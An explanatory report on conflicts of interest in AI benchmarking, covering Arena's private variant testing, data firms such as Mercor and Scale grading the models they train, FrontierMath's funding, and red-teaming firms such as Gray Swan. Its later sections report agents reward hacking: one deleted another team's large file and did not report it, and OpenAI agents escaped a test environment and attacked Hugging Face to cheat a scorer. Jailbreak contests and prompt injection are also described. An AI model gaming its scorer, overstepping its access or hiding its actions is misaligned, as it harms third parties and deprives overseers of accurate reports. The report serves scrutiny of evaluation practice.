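Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores didn't really differ. That is true, but the selection effect comes from this kind of random difference. A lab that can see both scores and publish only one will choose 1,069 over 1,052, and the leaderboard's readers won't see the lower score.

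Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported gains of around 100 points. In its stronger objection, Arena pointed out that this number depended on how much the simulated variants differed from one another, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper also reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants but only about 50 from testing 20. Testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different set-up.

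Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If Arena assumed the variants were equally good, its estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so at 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current rules, it would be about 8.5 points, and the best of 27 variants would gain about 17 points. Arena's figures and the example above are therefore much closer to each other than to 100.

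Arena added that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. If 1,000 test votes produced a 20-point error and stayed in the calculation, 2,000 new votes would reduce the error to about 7 points. New votes correct for luck, but variants usually differ in quality too. If their true Arena scores also varied by about 10 points, the best of 27 would appear about 28 points better than average, and roughly half of that lead would remain however many people voted.

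Arena sees the lasting part as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help a lab find its best model. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want. But Singh and colleagues note that the voters lean towards software developers, and that one published sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The Maverick episode shows how far a lab may go to suit these voters. Even if every vote is honest, a lab that tests many variants on Arena will tend to select for its voters' tastes.

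### The rest of Arena's reply

Arena said the paper had undercounted open models, which took part in 40.9% of battles by Arena's statistics. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is over which models count as open.

Arena objected that the 112% gain in the training experiment was not a gain on the live leaderboard, because the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, not by human votes. That is a fair objection to applying the 112% figure to the leaderboard, but the experiment still suggests that the training would improve a model's live ranking, because Arena itself published the question set and scores on it closely track the live rankings.

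Arena also denied favouring large labs. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But some of Cohere's tests were part of the study, and the paper says Cohere had never tested privately on Arena before the study. Arena's rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same reply Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants. This suggests that a small developer reading the old rules might not have known this was allowed.

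Finally, Arena said that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often make several of them. This explains part of the gap in data, but the gap remains, and the extra data may help the leading labs stay ahead.

The study's data ends five months before Arena began selling AI Evaluations, so none of these findings shows that a lab bought a better rank. Singh and colleagues think the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large developers. Arena needed popular models to attract visitors, so labs had influence over it before they were customers.

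### What have the new rules changed?

Arena rewrote its rules in May 2025 and has revised them since. The first column below comes from LMArena (2025), and the second from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in April 2026.

| | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Warning label on a new model's score | Until 2,000 fresh votes, if the lab tested more than 10 variants at once | Until "enough" fresh votes, for any model tested before release |
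| How often a model appears | Published numerical weights | "Typically uniform", with adjustments |
| Data for the public | All votes behind the leaderboard, from July 2025 | "A fraction of the data" |

The warning label now covers more models, but Arena decides how many votes are enough. The loss of the published weights matters more. In 2025 a new model had a weight of 5 until it collected 3,000 votes, then a weight of 1, while the ten highest-ranked models had a weight of 3. An outsider with the vote data could have checked whether Arena followed these rules, but nobody can check "typically uniform" in the same way. The April 2026 text gave an example of an adjustment, which was showing new or leading models more often. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops the example and mentions only leaderboard integrity and user experience.

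Arena has made other helpful changes. It now keeps a public list of retired models. It also directly addresses what Meta did by requiring a lab that wants a score for a model before its official release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the score if the two differ.

Arena says it reweights votes so that its scores stay unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for a model that meets too many weak opponents, but it can't restore scores that a lab chose not to publish or offset the extra questions that a frequently shown model receives. Under the current rules, labs can still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately, and Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help labs improve their models. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased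 one.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, suggesting a limit of three variants at a time. That limit would cut the expected gain from 20 points to about 8, assuming equally good variants and a standard error of 10 points. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It charges by use, so a cap would probably cost it money, whereas a list of retired models costs almost nothing.

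When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all public models in the same way "regardless of any commercial interest". Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that the business depends on customers believing this. A leaderboard that labs could openly buy would soon be worthless to them, so Arena has a strong reason to avoid crude favouritism, but less reason to avoid small advantages that outsiders can't see. To test the promise, outsiders would need the votes, a list of paying customers, and the number of variants behind each published score. They could then check whether customers' models appear more often than other models, or fall further once new votes arrive.

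### Ranking sites with other sources of income

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides part of its testing process. The term covers both Arena, where the public supplies the questions, and sites whose own staff choose the questions and keep them secret. The second kind of site can't give a lab an advantage by showing its model to more visitors, but readers have to trust the staff's choice of questions.

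Artificial Analysis runs standard tests on released models and combines the results into an index. It sells subscriptions to businesses choosing between models, and private benchmarking to AI companies, so it too has customers among the firms it ranks. Its founders say that nobody can pay to appear in the public rankings. They also say they test through accounts that don't identify them, so that a company can't serve them a better model than it gives everyone else. Testing this way protects the results from the company being tested, but outsiders can't tell from it how Artificial Analysis treats its own customers.

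Vals AI sells evaluation services and specialises in professional work such as law and finance, where it keeps many of its questions private. Private questions don't always make scores more useful. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, private test sets narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden questions rewarded. Keeping questions private also doesn't prevent selective publication. Vals let companies withdraw from its 2025 study of legal AI products before the results came out, and LexisNexis did.

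Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its own benchmark results, gets much of its money from grants, and Coefficient Giving is a major donor. It depends less on sales to labs than Arena does, but it does commissioned work, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark.

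## Should firms that sell training data also grade the models?

Data-labelling firms depend on labs for income more heavily than Epoch does, and some of them also publish rankings of the labs' models.

Suppose a lab's model keeps misreading one type of contract. The lab can order new tasks aimed at that weakness from a firm such as Mercor, as *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) explains. The firm hires lawyers to write the tasks and a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer must contain. The lab can use the finished tasks to measure its model or to train it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high mark. Once the model has trained on a task, that task is no longer a fair test of the model.

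A firm that sells training data and also grades models can profit from the scores it gives. Low scores create demand for data that would raise them, and a customer's higher scores afterwards help the firm advertise its data. This conflict of interest matters even if no scores are falsified, because the firm also chooses which skills to test.

### Mercor's tests and its training data

Mercor started in 2023 by matching Indian engineers with American start-ups. It now supplies experts and data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Sacra puts its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 70% more than in all of 2025. According to 周, 91% of this came from companies that build general-purpose models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody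 backed the startup* that annualized revenue had reached $2 billion by June.

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026), lists among the investors the chipmaker Nvidia, which is also an important customer. Mercor has told investors that it expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but for now losing one or two of them would hurt it badly.

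Surge AI also sells labs both training data and evaluation services. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), it specialises in human preference data, which records which of several answers people like best. Mercor is the clearest example of the overlap because it advertises the two services side by side.

Mercor's best-known benchmarks are the APEX series, which cover work such as banking, law, medicine and software engineering. One of them, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks. Mercor's sales catalogue, *Off-the-shelf data*, offers labs 2,620 tasks under the same name to train on. Strategic customers can also buy regular evaluations of their models and analyses of the models' failures. Foody says that Mercor's work for labs and for other businesses draws on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure", and presents this as an advantage.

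The rankings don't show crude favouritism towards partners. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes an engineering test that Mercor built with Google. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first on that test with 48.3%, and Google's best model came fourth with 40.6%. But Google's models took the first two places on APEX-Agents, with the leader scoring 84.2%. To interpret that score, a reader would need to know whether Google, or any of the labs below it, had bought the matching training tasks.

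### Why labs and governments want these tests

New questions from experts can expose weaknesses that a familiar public test misses. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses 500 software problems from public projects, so their solutions may be in a model's training data. On Mercor's runs of that test, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 95.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 82.9%. On an extended version, for which Mercor wrote 50 new tasks, Fable 5 fell to 78.7%, while the DeepSeek model scored 82.7%.

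With so few new tasks, the four-point gap between the models on the extended version could easily be chance. Fable 5's 17-point fall is less likely to be chance. Leaked answers could explain it, but the new tasks may also be harder or require different skills. Mercor's additions to another test, Humanity's Last Exam, seem to be easier than the original questions, since one OpenAI model scored 44.9% on the original and 70.7% on the extended version.

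Good tests are also expensive to write. For each debugging task in one APEX benchmark, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system records and hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. They also set up chat logs, monitoring software and a reference solution. Mercor has advertised pay of $70 to $80 an hour for bilingual experts in Chinese law. A firm that already recruits these people and checks their work for its training business can produce a test for much less than a university starting from nothing.

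Selling training data makes the tests affordable, but it can also make them less useful. Mercor's catalogue offers 12,000 tasks for training and describes them as a "contamination-resistant successor to SWE-bench". Even if none of the 50 test tasks is among them, a lab that trains on thousands of similar tasks will be better prepared for the test than its competitors.

### Scale AI becomes an examiner

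Scale AI, founded in 2016, built its business on labelling text and images for customers including Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November 2023 it set up the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, or SEAL, a research group. SEAL's first public rankings, which Scale paid for itself, covered coding, mathematics, following instructions and working in several languages. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) promised private questions "that can't be gamed", written and marked by experts whose knowledge Scale had checked.

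A lab that hosts its own model can record the private questions used to test it and train its next model on them. Scale therefore decided that, by default, it would rank a model only if the developer had not had a model tested on those questions before. It could make exceptions for major launches, greying out the entry and noting the risk.

This is a sensible rule for a problem that many benchmarks ignore, but it doesn't cover what Scale's own staff and contractors know when they write training data for the labs in the ranking. In the same announcement, Scale made Scale Evaluation generally available, a product that labs and other customers could use to analyse and improve their models.

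Scale then took on a semi-official role under an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The institute and SEAL would design tests together, and Scale would run them. Labs could choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with the government, so a lab could keep a bad result private. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own expensive testing facilities. Although the institute would help design the tests, the company running them also sold training data to labs.

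### Meta buys 49% of Scale

In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, in a deal that valued the company at more than $29 billion. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) gives the price as $14.3 billion, and *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025) gives it as about $15 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta, and Scale expected only a small number of its roughly 1,500 employees to follow. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive and told customers that Scale was still committed to working with them.

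Rival labs still had reason to worry, because a lab's orders for training data can reveal what it is working on and where its models are weak, and Meta now owned almost half of Scale. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. Reuters reported that Google planned to leave too.

OpenAI said that it had begun winding down its work with Scale before Meta's deal because it needed more specialised expertise, and that Scale supplied only a small part of its data. An earlier Forbes report that the work had been winding down for months supports this. But the previous week, OpenAI's chief financial officer had signalled that the company would keep working with Scale, so the deal may have influenced the decision or its timing. OpenAI increasingly turned to other suppliers, including Mercor. This protected its plans from Meta, but Mercor also tests the models of labs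 that buy its data.

### What a non-voting stake controls

Shareholders without votes generally can't elect directors or decide whether to sell the company. They still own their share of its value, so Meta gains about $49 million for every $100 million increase in Scale's value. An investor can also negotiate separate rights, such as access to information or a veto over certain decisions, and still have its stake described as "non-voting".

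Meta is also still a Scale customer, and Wang is now Scale's chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The executive responsible for Meta's models therefore chairs the board of a company that ranks them. This seems a more direct conflict of interest than Meta's shareholding.

The field's rules fit this case poorly. Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they test, but that wouldn't cover this case, because the tested company owns part of the evaluator. AEF-1 bars organisational or financial control by the tested company. Scale could argue that Meta has no control because it has no votes, but Wang's two jobs would make that difficult to argue.

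A conflict like this can cast doubt even on results that Scale had little chance to influence. Scale created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, before Meta invested in Scale. Mercor ran the test on the models itself, and in late 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led its ranking with 57.9%, half a point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. With 2,158 questions, the standard error of each score is about one point, so the two models are effectively tied. A half-point lead would be much harder to trust on a new private test that Scale had written and marked itself.

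### Scale's evaluation work since the deal

Scale kept publishing rankings, and in September 2025 it released SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard based on votes that breaks the results down by region, profession and age group. Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voters come from more than 100 countries and receive free access to expensive models instead of pay. Scale therefore doesn't rely on a small panel of experts, but it still runs the site, chooses who takes part and calculates the scores.

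Scale AI's main interests have shifted to business applications. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, expects sales of these applications to overtake data sales within 18 months. The company's customers now include the Mayo Clinic, the accounting firm EY and the US Department of Defense.

In December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps labs refine and evaluate their models, but said it was still investing in that business. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, describes OpenAI and Google as labs the team serves, so their break with Scale may have been less complete than 2025 reports suggested. If Scale loses most of its lab customers other than Meta, it will have less reason to please labs in general, but its ties to Meta will stand out more.

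### Can honest judges favour a firm's own data?

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that firms that both sell training data and grade models may produce biased results even when everyone acts in good faith. The most obvious risk is that some test questions closely resemble the training data. The same people may also write training examples and later grade test answers. If they prefer a certain style, they will teach it to their customers' models and then reward it in the test.

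The paper simulated the second risk with two imaginary companies, Alpha and Beta. OpenAI's GPT-4o played Alpha's experts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's, because the two models had almost the same Arena rating at the time. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained Model A on Alpha's answers and Model B on Beta's. Both new models then answered 805 further questions, and Alpha and Beta each judged which model's answer was better. No test questions leaked to either model.

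| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 | 396 | 1,003 | 996 |
| Beta (Claude) | 314 | 489 | 959 | 1,040 |

Model A led by 7 points when the company that supplied its training data judged it, and trailed by 81 points when the other company did. A lab could therefore move up a ranking by buying its training data from the company that runs the ranking, even if neither side cheats.

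The paper reports a self-bias of about 26% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude. It calculates the first figure by dividing the difference between the two judges' votes for Model A (407 − 314 = 93) by their average, 360.5. For Claude, it divides the difference in votes for Model B, also 93, by a larger average. Both percentages therefore come from the same disagreement. Nearly all the bias would be Claude's if the two models were equally good, and all of it would be GPT-4o's if Model B deserved 61% of the votes. The experiment shows that the judges' preferences differ in the direction the paper predicted, but not how much each judge's bias contributes to the difference.

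The judges were also AI models, and each represented an entire company. A real firm employs many people with different tastes, which could cancel out some of the bias. But shared rubrics and training could preserve it, because they are meant to make graders agree.

Mercor has used its own benchmark, APEX-Agents, to test how much its data helps. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes an experiment in which a partner company trained GLM 4.6, a model anyone can download, on 874 Mercor tasks. Before training, the model completed 3.8% of the benchmark's 480 tasks (about 18) on its first attempt. After training, its overall score nearly doubled and its corporate law score tripled.

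The test used none of the training tasks or their simulated workplaces, so the model had to apply what it had learned to new cases. The law example that Foody and colleagues describe looks like real progress. The original model accepted a company's tax documents at face value, while the trained one read the tax code and checked the payments. But the experiment measured progress only on Mercor's own benchmark, and some of the gain could have come from learning how Mercor's experts set tasks and award marks. Testing the same model on another firm's legal tasks would help show how much of the gain reflects a general improvement in legal work.

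Firms could do much to reduce these conflicts without giving up either business. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points to finance, where firms have to build barriers between departments with conflicting interests. A data firm could keep its test writers separate from its training staff and disclose which of the labs it ranks are its customers. It could also have a competitor's experts grade a sample of the answers. If both firms' experts rank the models in the same order, readers have less reason to worry that the ranking reflects one firm's house style.

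### FrontierMath and the lab that owned the questions

Separating training data sales from model grading wouldn't help if the lab being tested buys the test. Epoch AI created FrontierMath to measure advanced mathematical ability with new, unpublished problems, some of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%.

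Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for the benchmark, commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch had first approached several other potential funders, which supports the argument that few organisations will pay for expert tests on this scale.

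The mathematicians who wrote the problems generally didn't know this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post by one of Epoch's contractors, says most of them believed the questions and answers would stay private and only Epoch would run the test. Epoch had asked them to keep the problems confidential to prevent leaks. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from revealing the funding until around the day o3 was announced, and the contractor says Epoch didn't tell the mathematicians even then. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after the post appeared (Fortune, 2025).

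Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that a held-back set of questions let Epoch check models independently. But according to a forum post by bruce, the project's lead soon pointed out that this set did not yet exist. Epoch therefore could not have used it to check o3's score when OpenAI announced the result.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but a lab can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It can pick the version of its model that scores best, as labs can on Arena, or study the problems to decide what kind of mathematics to train its models on. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems to check its models in this way.

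Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access, and the 50 held-back questions allow an independent check, though a fairly weak one because the set is small. If a model has a true success rate of 25%, its score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with less than 3 points on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch could catch a model that had memorised the answers, but it would probably miss one that had gained five points from practice on similar problems.

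## Who owns the red-teaming firms, and what else do they sell?

OpenAI paid for the questions in FrontierMath. In March 2026 it agreed to buy Promptfoo, a testing company which makes software that businesses use to find weaknesses in AI products. Labs also hire red-teaming firms, sponsor those firms' contests and sometimes invest in companies that study the labs' models.

A lab hires a firm to attack an unreleased model so that it can find weaknesses while it can still fix them, and the firm usually reports only to the lab. The same firm may also produce public assessments, which outsiders use to decide whether to trust a model. A lab has good reason to want a harsh tester for the private work and a lenient one for the public work.

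### Contract testing, contests and software

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company started by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, does most kinds of red-teaming. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. In its private contests, vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have had their usual safeguards removed. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers labs scores that compare successive versions of a model with each other and with competitors' models.

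This work can reach the public through a lab's system card. Gray Swan advertises that published cards have cited its research team. But the lab writes the card, so it decides which findings to quote.

Gray Swan also runs public contests on a site called Arena, which is unrelated to the ranking company of the same name. Contestants win money by getting models to break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in a month-long contest with AISI. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported the contest, and the American institute now called CAISI joined as a judge, according to Gray Swan (2025). Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't favour a lab.

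Bug-bounty platforms such as HackerOne also recruit outsiders, but their customers normally pay for each genuine flaw reported rather than awarding prizes to the best performers. Automated software, such as Promptfoo and Gray Swan's Shade, needs fewer people. Both tools generate attacks and record how a model responds, and Gray Swan trains its attacking model on strategies from its contests.

Skilled people are still hard to replace. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack frontier models now that the targets are agents rather than simple chatbots. The company's contest community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. A firm that maintains such a community controls part of the evaluation infrastructure. Even AISI, which has its own technical staff,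 used Gray Swan's platform to reach these people.

Testing can also help a firm sell protection. Gray Swan's Cygnal monitors AI products in use and blocks attacks on them. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, written by one of Gray Swan's investors, argues that other businesses will face next year the attacks that labs discover now. Gray Swan can therefore turn what it learns from testing into a defence before its competitors do. Combining testing with protection is useful to customers, but it gives the firm a reason to publish tests in which unprotected models do badly.

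Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026, as Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. One investor was the venture arm of Snowflake, a data company that is building Gray Swan's Cygnal into its own AI products. Apollo Research is stricter about taking money from labs. It generally charges market rates for evaluations but refuses separate grants or investments from the organisations it tests.

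The table compares these firms with Promptfoo and with two companies that assess labs from the inside, Goodfire and Accenture.

| Firm | Owner or investors | Labs it works with | What else it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Wing Venture Capital, Madrona, Snowflake Ventures, Samsung Next and others | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Google DeepMind | Software that blocks attacks |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, under the March 2026 agreement; earlier investors included Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz | Mainly serves businesses that use AI | Security and compliance software |
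| Apollo Research | Refuses investment from labs it tests | Anthropic, OpenAI | A monitoring product |
| Goodfire | Anthropic invested in 2025 | OpenAI | Software for studying a model's internal workings |
| Accenture | Public shareholders | Anthropic | Consulting, including help with adopting OpenAI's products |

### What OpenAI promised Promptfoo's users

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Two years later, they reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had 23 employees and that more than 350,000 developers had used its software. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* gives Promptfoo's valuation as $86 million in July 2025. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for the company.

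OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and would keep developing the open-source version. Webster and D'Angelo promised that the software would still support "a diverse range of providers and models".

Even if OpenAI goes back on its open-source promise, anyone can still inspect the code already published, copy it and develop their own version. But that version would need its own programmers, and OpenAI now employs the people who know the software best.

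The promise of neutrality is weaker, because neither announcement sets a minimum period for it or gives anyone outside OpenAI a say in which tests to add or which models to support first. OpenAI could keep supporting every rival's models while concentrating new tests on problems its own models handle well. There is no evidence that it has done so, and most users are testing their own products, not reporting to the public on a lab's safety. Still, a business that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now relies on a tool that OpenAI controls.

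### The reported offer for Goodfire

The Information reported that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a social media post cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable another way. It is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access to some of the lab's internal systems.

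Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire's managers care about staying separate. But if OpenAI might bid again, Goodfire's owners still have a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with it. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it could profit either from selling its shares to OpenAI or from a report that hurt OpenAI, so the stake doesn't give Goodfire a clear reason to be harsh or lenient.

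How serious the conflict is also depends on who will use the findings. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. OpenAI gains little from a consultant who hides problems from its engineers. Goodfire's hopes of a sale would be more worrying if the public relied on it to judge whether OpenAI's models were safe.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them. A small shareholding might not count as ownership, and the condition doesn't expressly cover a possible takeover.

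Accenture seems a more straightforward case. Anthropic uses it as an evaluator, while The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* lists it among the consulting firms that OpenAI enlisted to help businesses adopt Frontier. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the success of Anthropic's competitor. If its Frontier business is significant, the arrangement doesn't meet the letter's condition.

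### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan's public work attracted more attention in December 2026, when the firm launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat, or "reward hack", by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting what it had done. The full test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

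| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Three other OpenAI models came between Astra and the two Claude models. The differences near the top are small compared with the uncertainty. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so Astra's lead of 3.3 points is about two standard errors before allowing for error in Astra's own score. Chance could explain why Astra beat Opus 5.5, but it is a less likely explanation for OpenAI models taking the top four places, and it can't explain the gap between either lab's models and Grok 4.7.

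The result was valuable to OpenAI because an outside test that ranked it best at avoiding cheating could reassure customers who remembered an incident from July 2026. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer.

### Zico Kolter's two positions

Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, as co-founder and chief scientist. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and was still chair of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, according to the foundation.

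OpenAI's safety panel, led by Kolter, can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He is not on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company but is allowed to attend its meetings. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025.

Kolter could therefore face a conflict of interest in either position. As a founder of Gray Swan, Kolter might influence a public test of a lab that Kolter helps oversee, or might have to judge a model as the committee's chair using evidence that OpenAI bought from Gray Swan. Readers can discuss the public ranking, but the committee's proceedings are confidential, and Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

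Kolter also has reasons to want Gray Swan's tests to be tough. His reputation would suffer if OpenAI released a dangerous model that Gray Swan had praised, and Gray Swan would struggle to sell evaluations to Anthropic or Google if they believed it favoured OpenAI. Both companies kept working with Gray Swan while Kolter held the two positions, whereas Meta's stake in Scale AI may have driven away some of Scale's customers.

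Neither organisation has kept the connection secret. When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, OpenAI disclosed that he was then Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Datadog's conference biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists both positions. But people looking at the cheating scores may not see these pages. Kolter's OpenAI role does not appear on Gray Swan's leadership page or on the tracker's front page, which links to a separate independence policy. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's launch report, also omits the role, even though it quotes Kolter at length. A one-line disclosure beside OpenAI's score would show readers the connection.

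Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes about them and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. For this ranking, a useful recusal would keep Kolter from choosing the scenarios, deciding what counts as cheating or approving the results. He has had some involvement with the tracker, since he promoted it in an interview with TechCrunch. A recusal at OpenAI would also have to cover committee decisions that rely on Gray Swan's tests.

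Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, joined Kolter's committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his CAISI role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Including other companies' models matters because a low score for Anthropic or Google can help OpenAI as much as a high score for OpenAI itself. The announcement mentions no recusal for Kolter, but it was mainly about Christiano's appointment.

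### Do the results favour OpenAI?

Results across the tracker don't simply favor OpenAI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan's partners and sponsors don't consistently do well either. Google DeepMind helped pay for the $300,000 contest in October 2026, yet one of its models came last on cheating. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection.

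OpenAI also did well when members of the public carried out the attacks. In November 2026, 4,508 people took part in a Gray Swan contest, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, failing in 0.3% of attempts. The contest tested resistance to attacks, not honesty in doing a job, so it can't confirm the cheating scores. But it makes it seem less likely that OpenAI's strong safety results in general were the choice of one person at Gray Swan.

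Gray Swan's products may create a stronger commercial interest than Kolter's board seat does. On 2 December the company added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name it has used for one of its products. It appears to be testing its own protected model on the same benchmark as other companies' models. The ordinary Nemotron had a 94.3% chance of failing at least once in 15 different attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 17% chance of success. Both figures describe the same weakness, but the larger one is more useful for selling protection.

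Outsiders can check only part of this work. Gray Swan lets anyone download and reuse its scores for each model and environment, so a researcher can recalculate the averages or see whether one environment determines the ranking. But it keeps the test items private, and without the full scenarios and the agents' actions, an outsider can't judge whether Gray Swan counted the right behaviour as cheating. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much the treatment of cheating can change a result.

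The same update added a credit for Meta to the cheating benchmark. Meta is also a customer, so readers need to know whether it helped design the test, supplied material or paid for some of the work.

Gray Swan could answer most of these questions without publishing the scenarios. It could share the scenarios with another evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, along with a sample of the agents' actions that omits the models' names. The evaluator would score the sample, rerun the test on Astra, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and report whether the order changed.

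## Who owns the records of attacks and private test questions?

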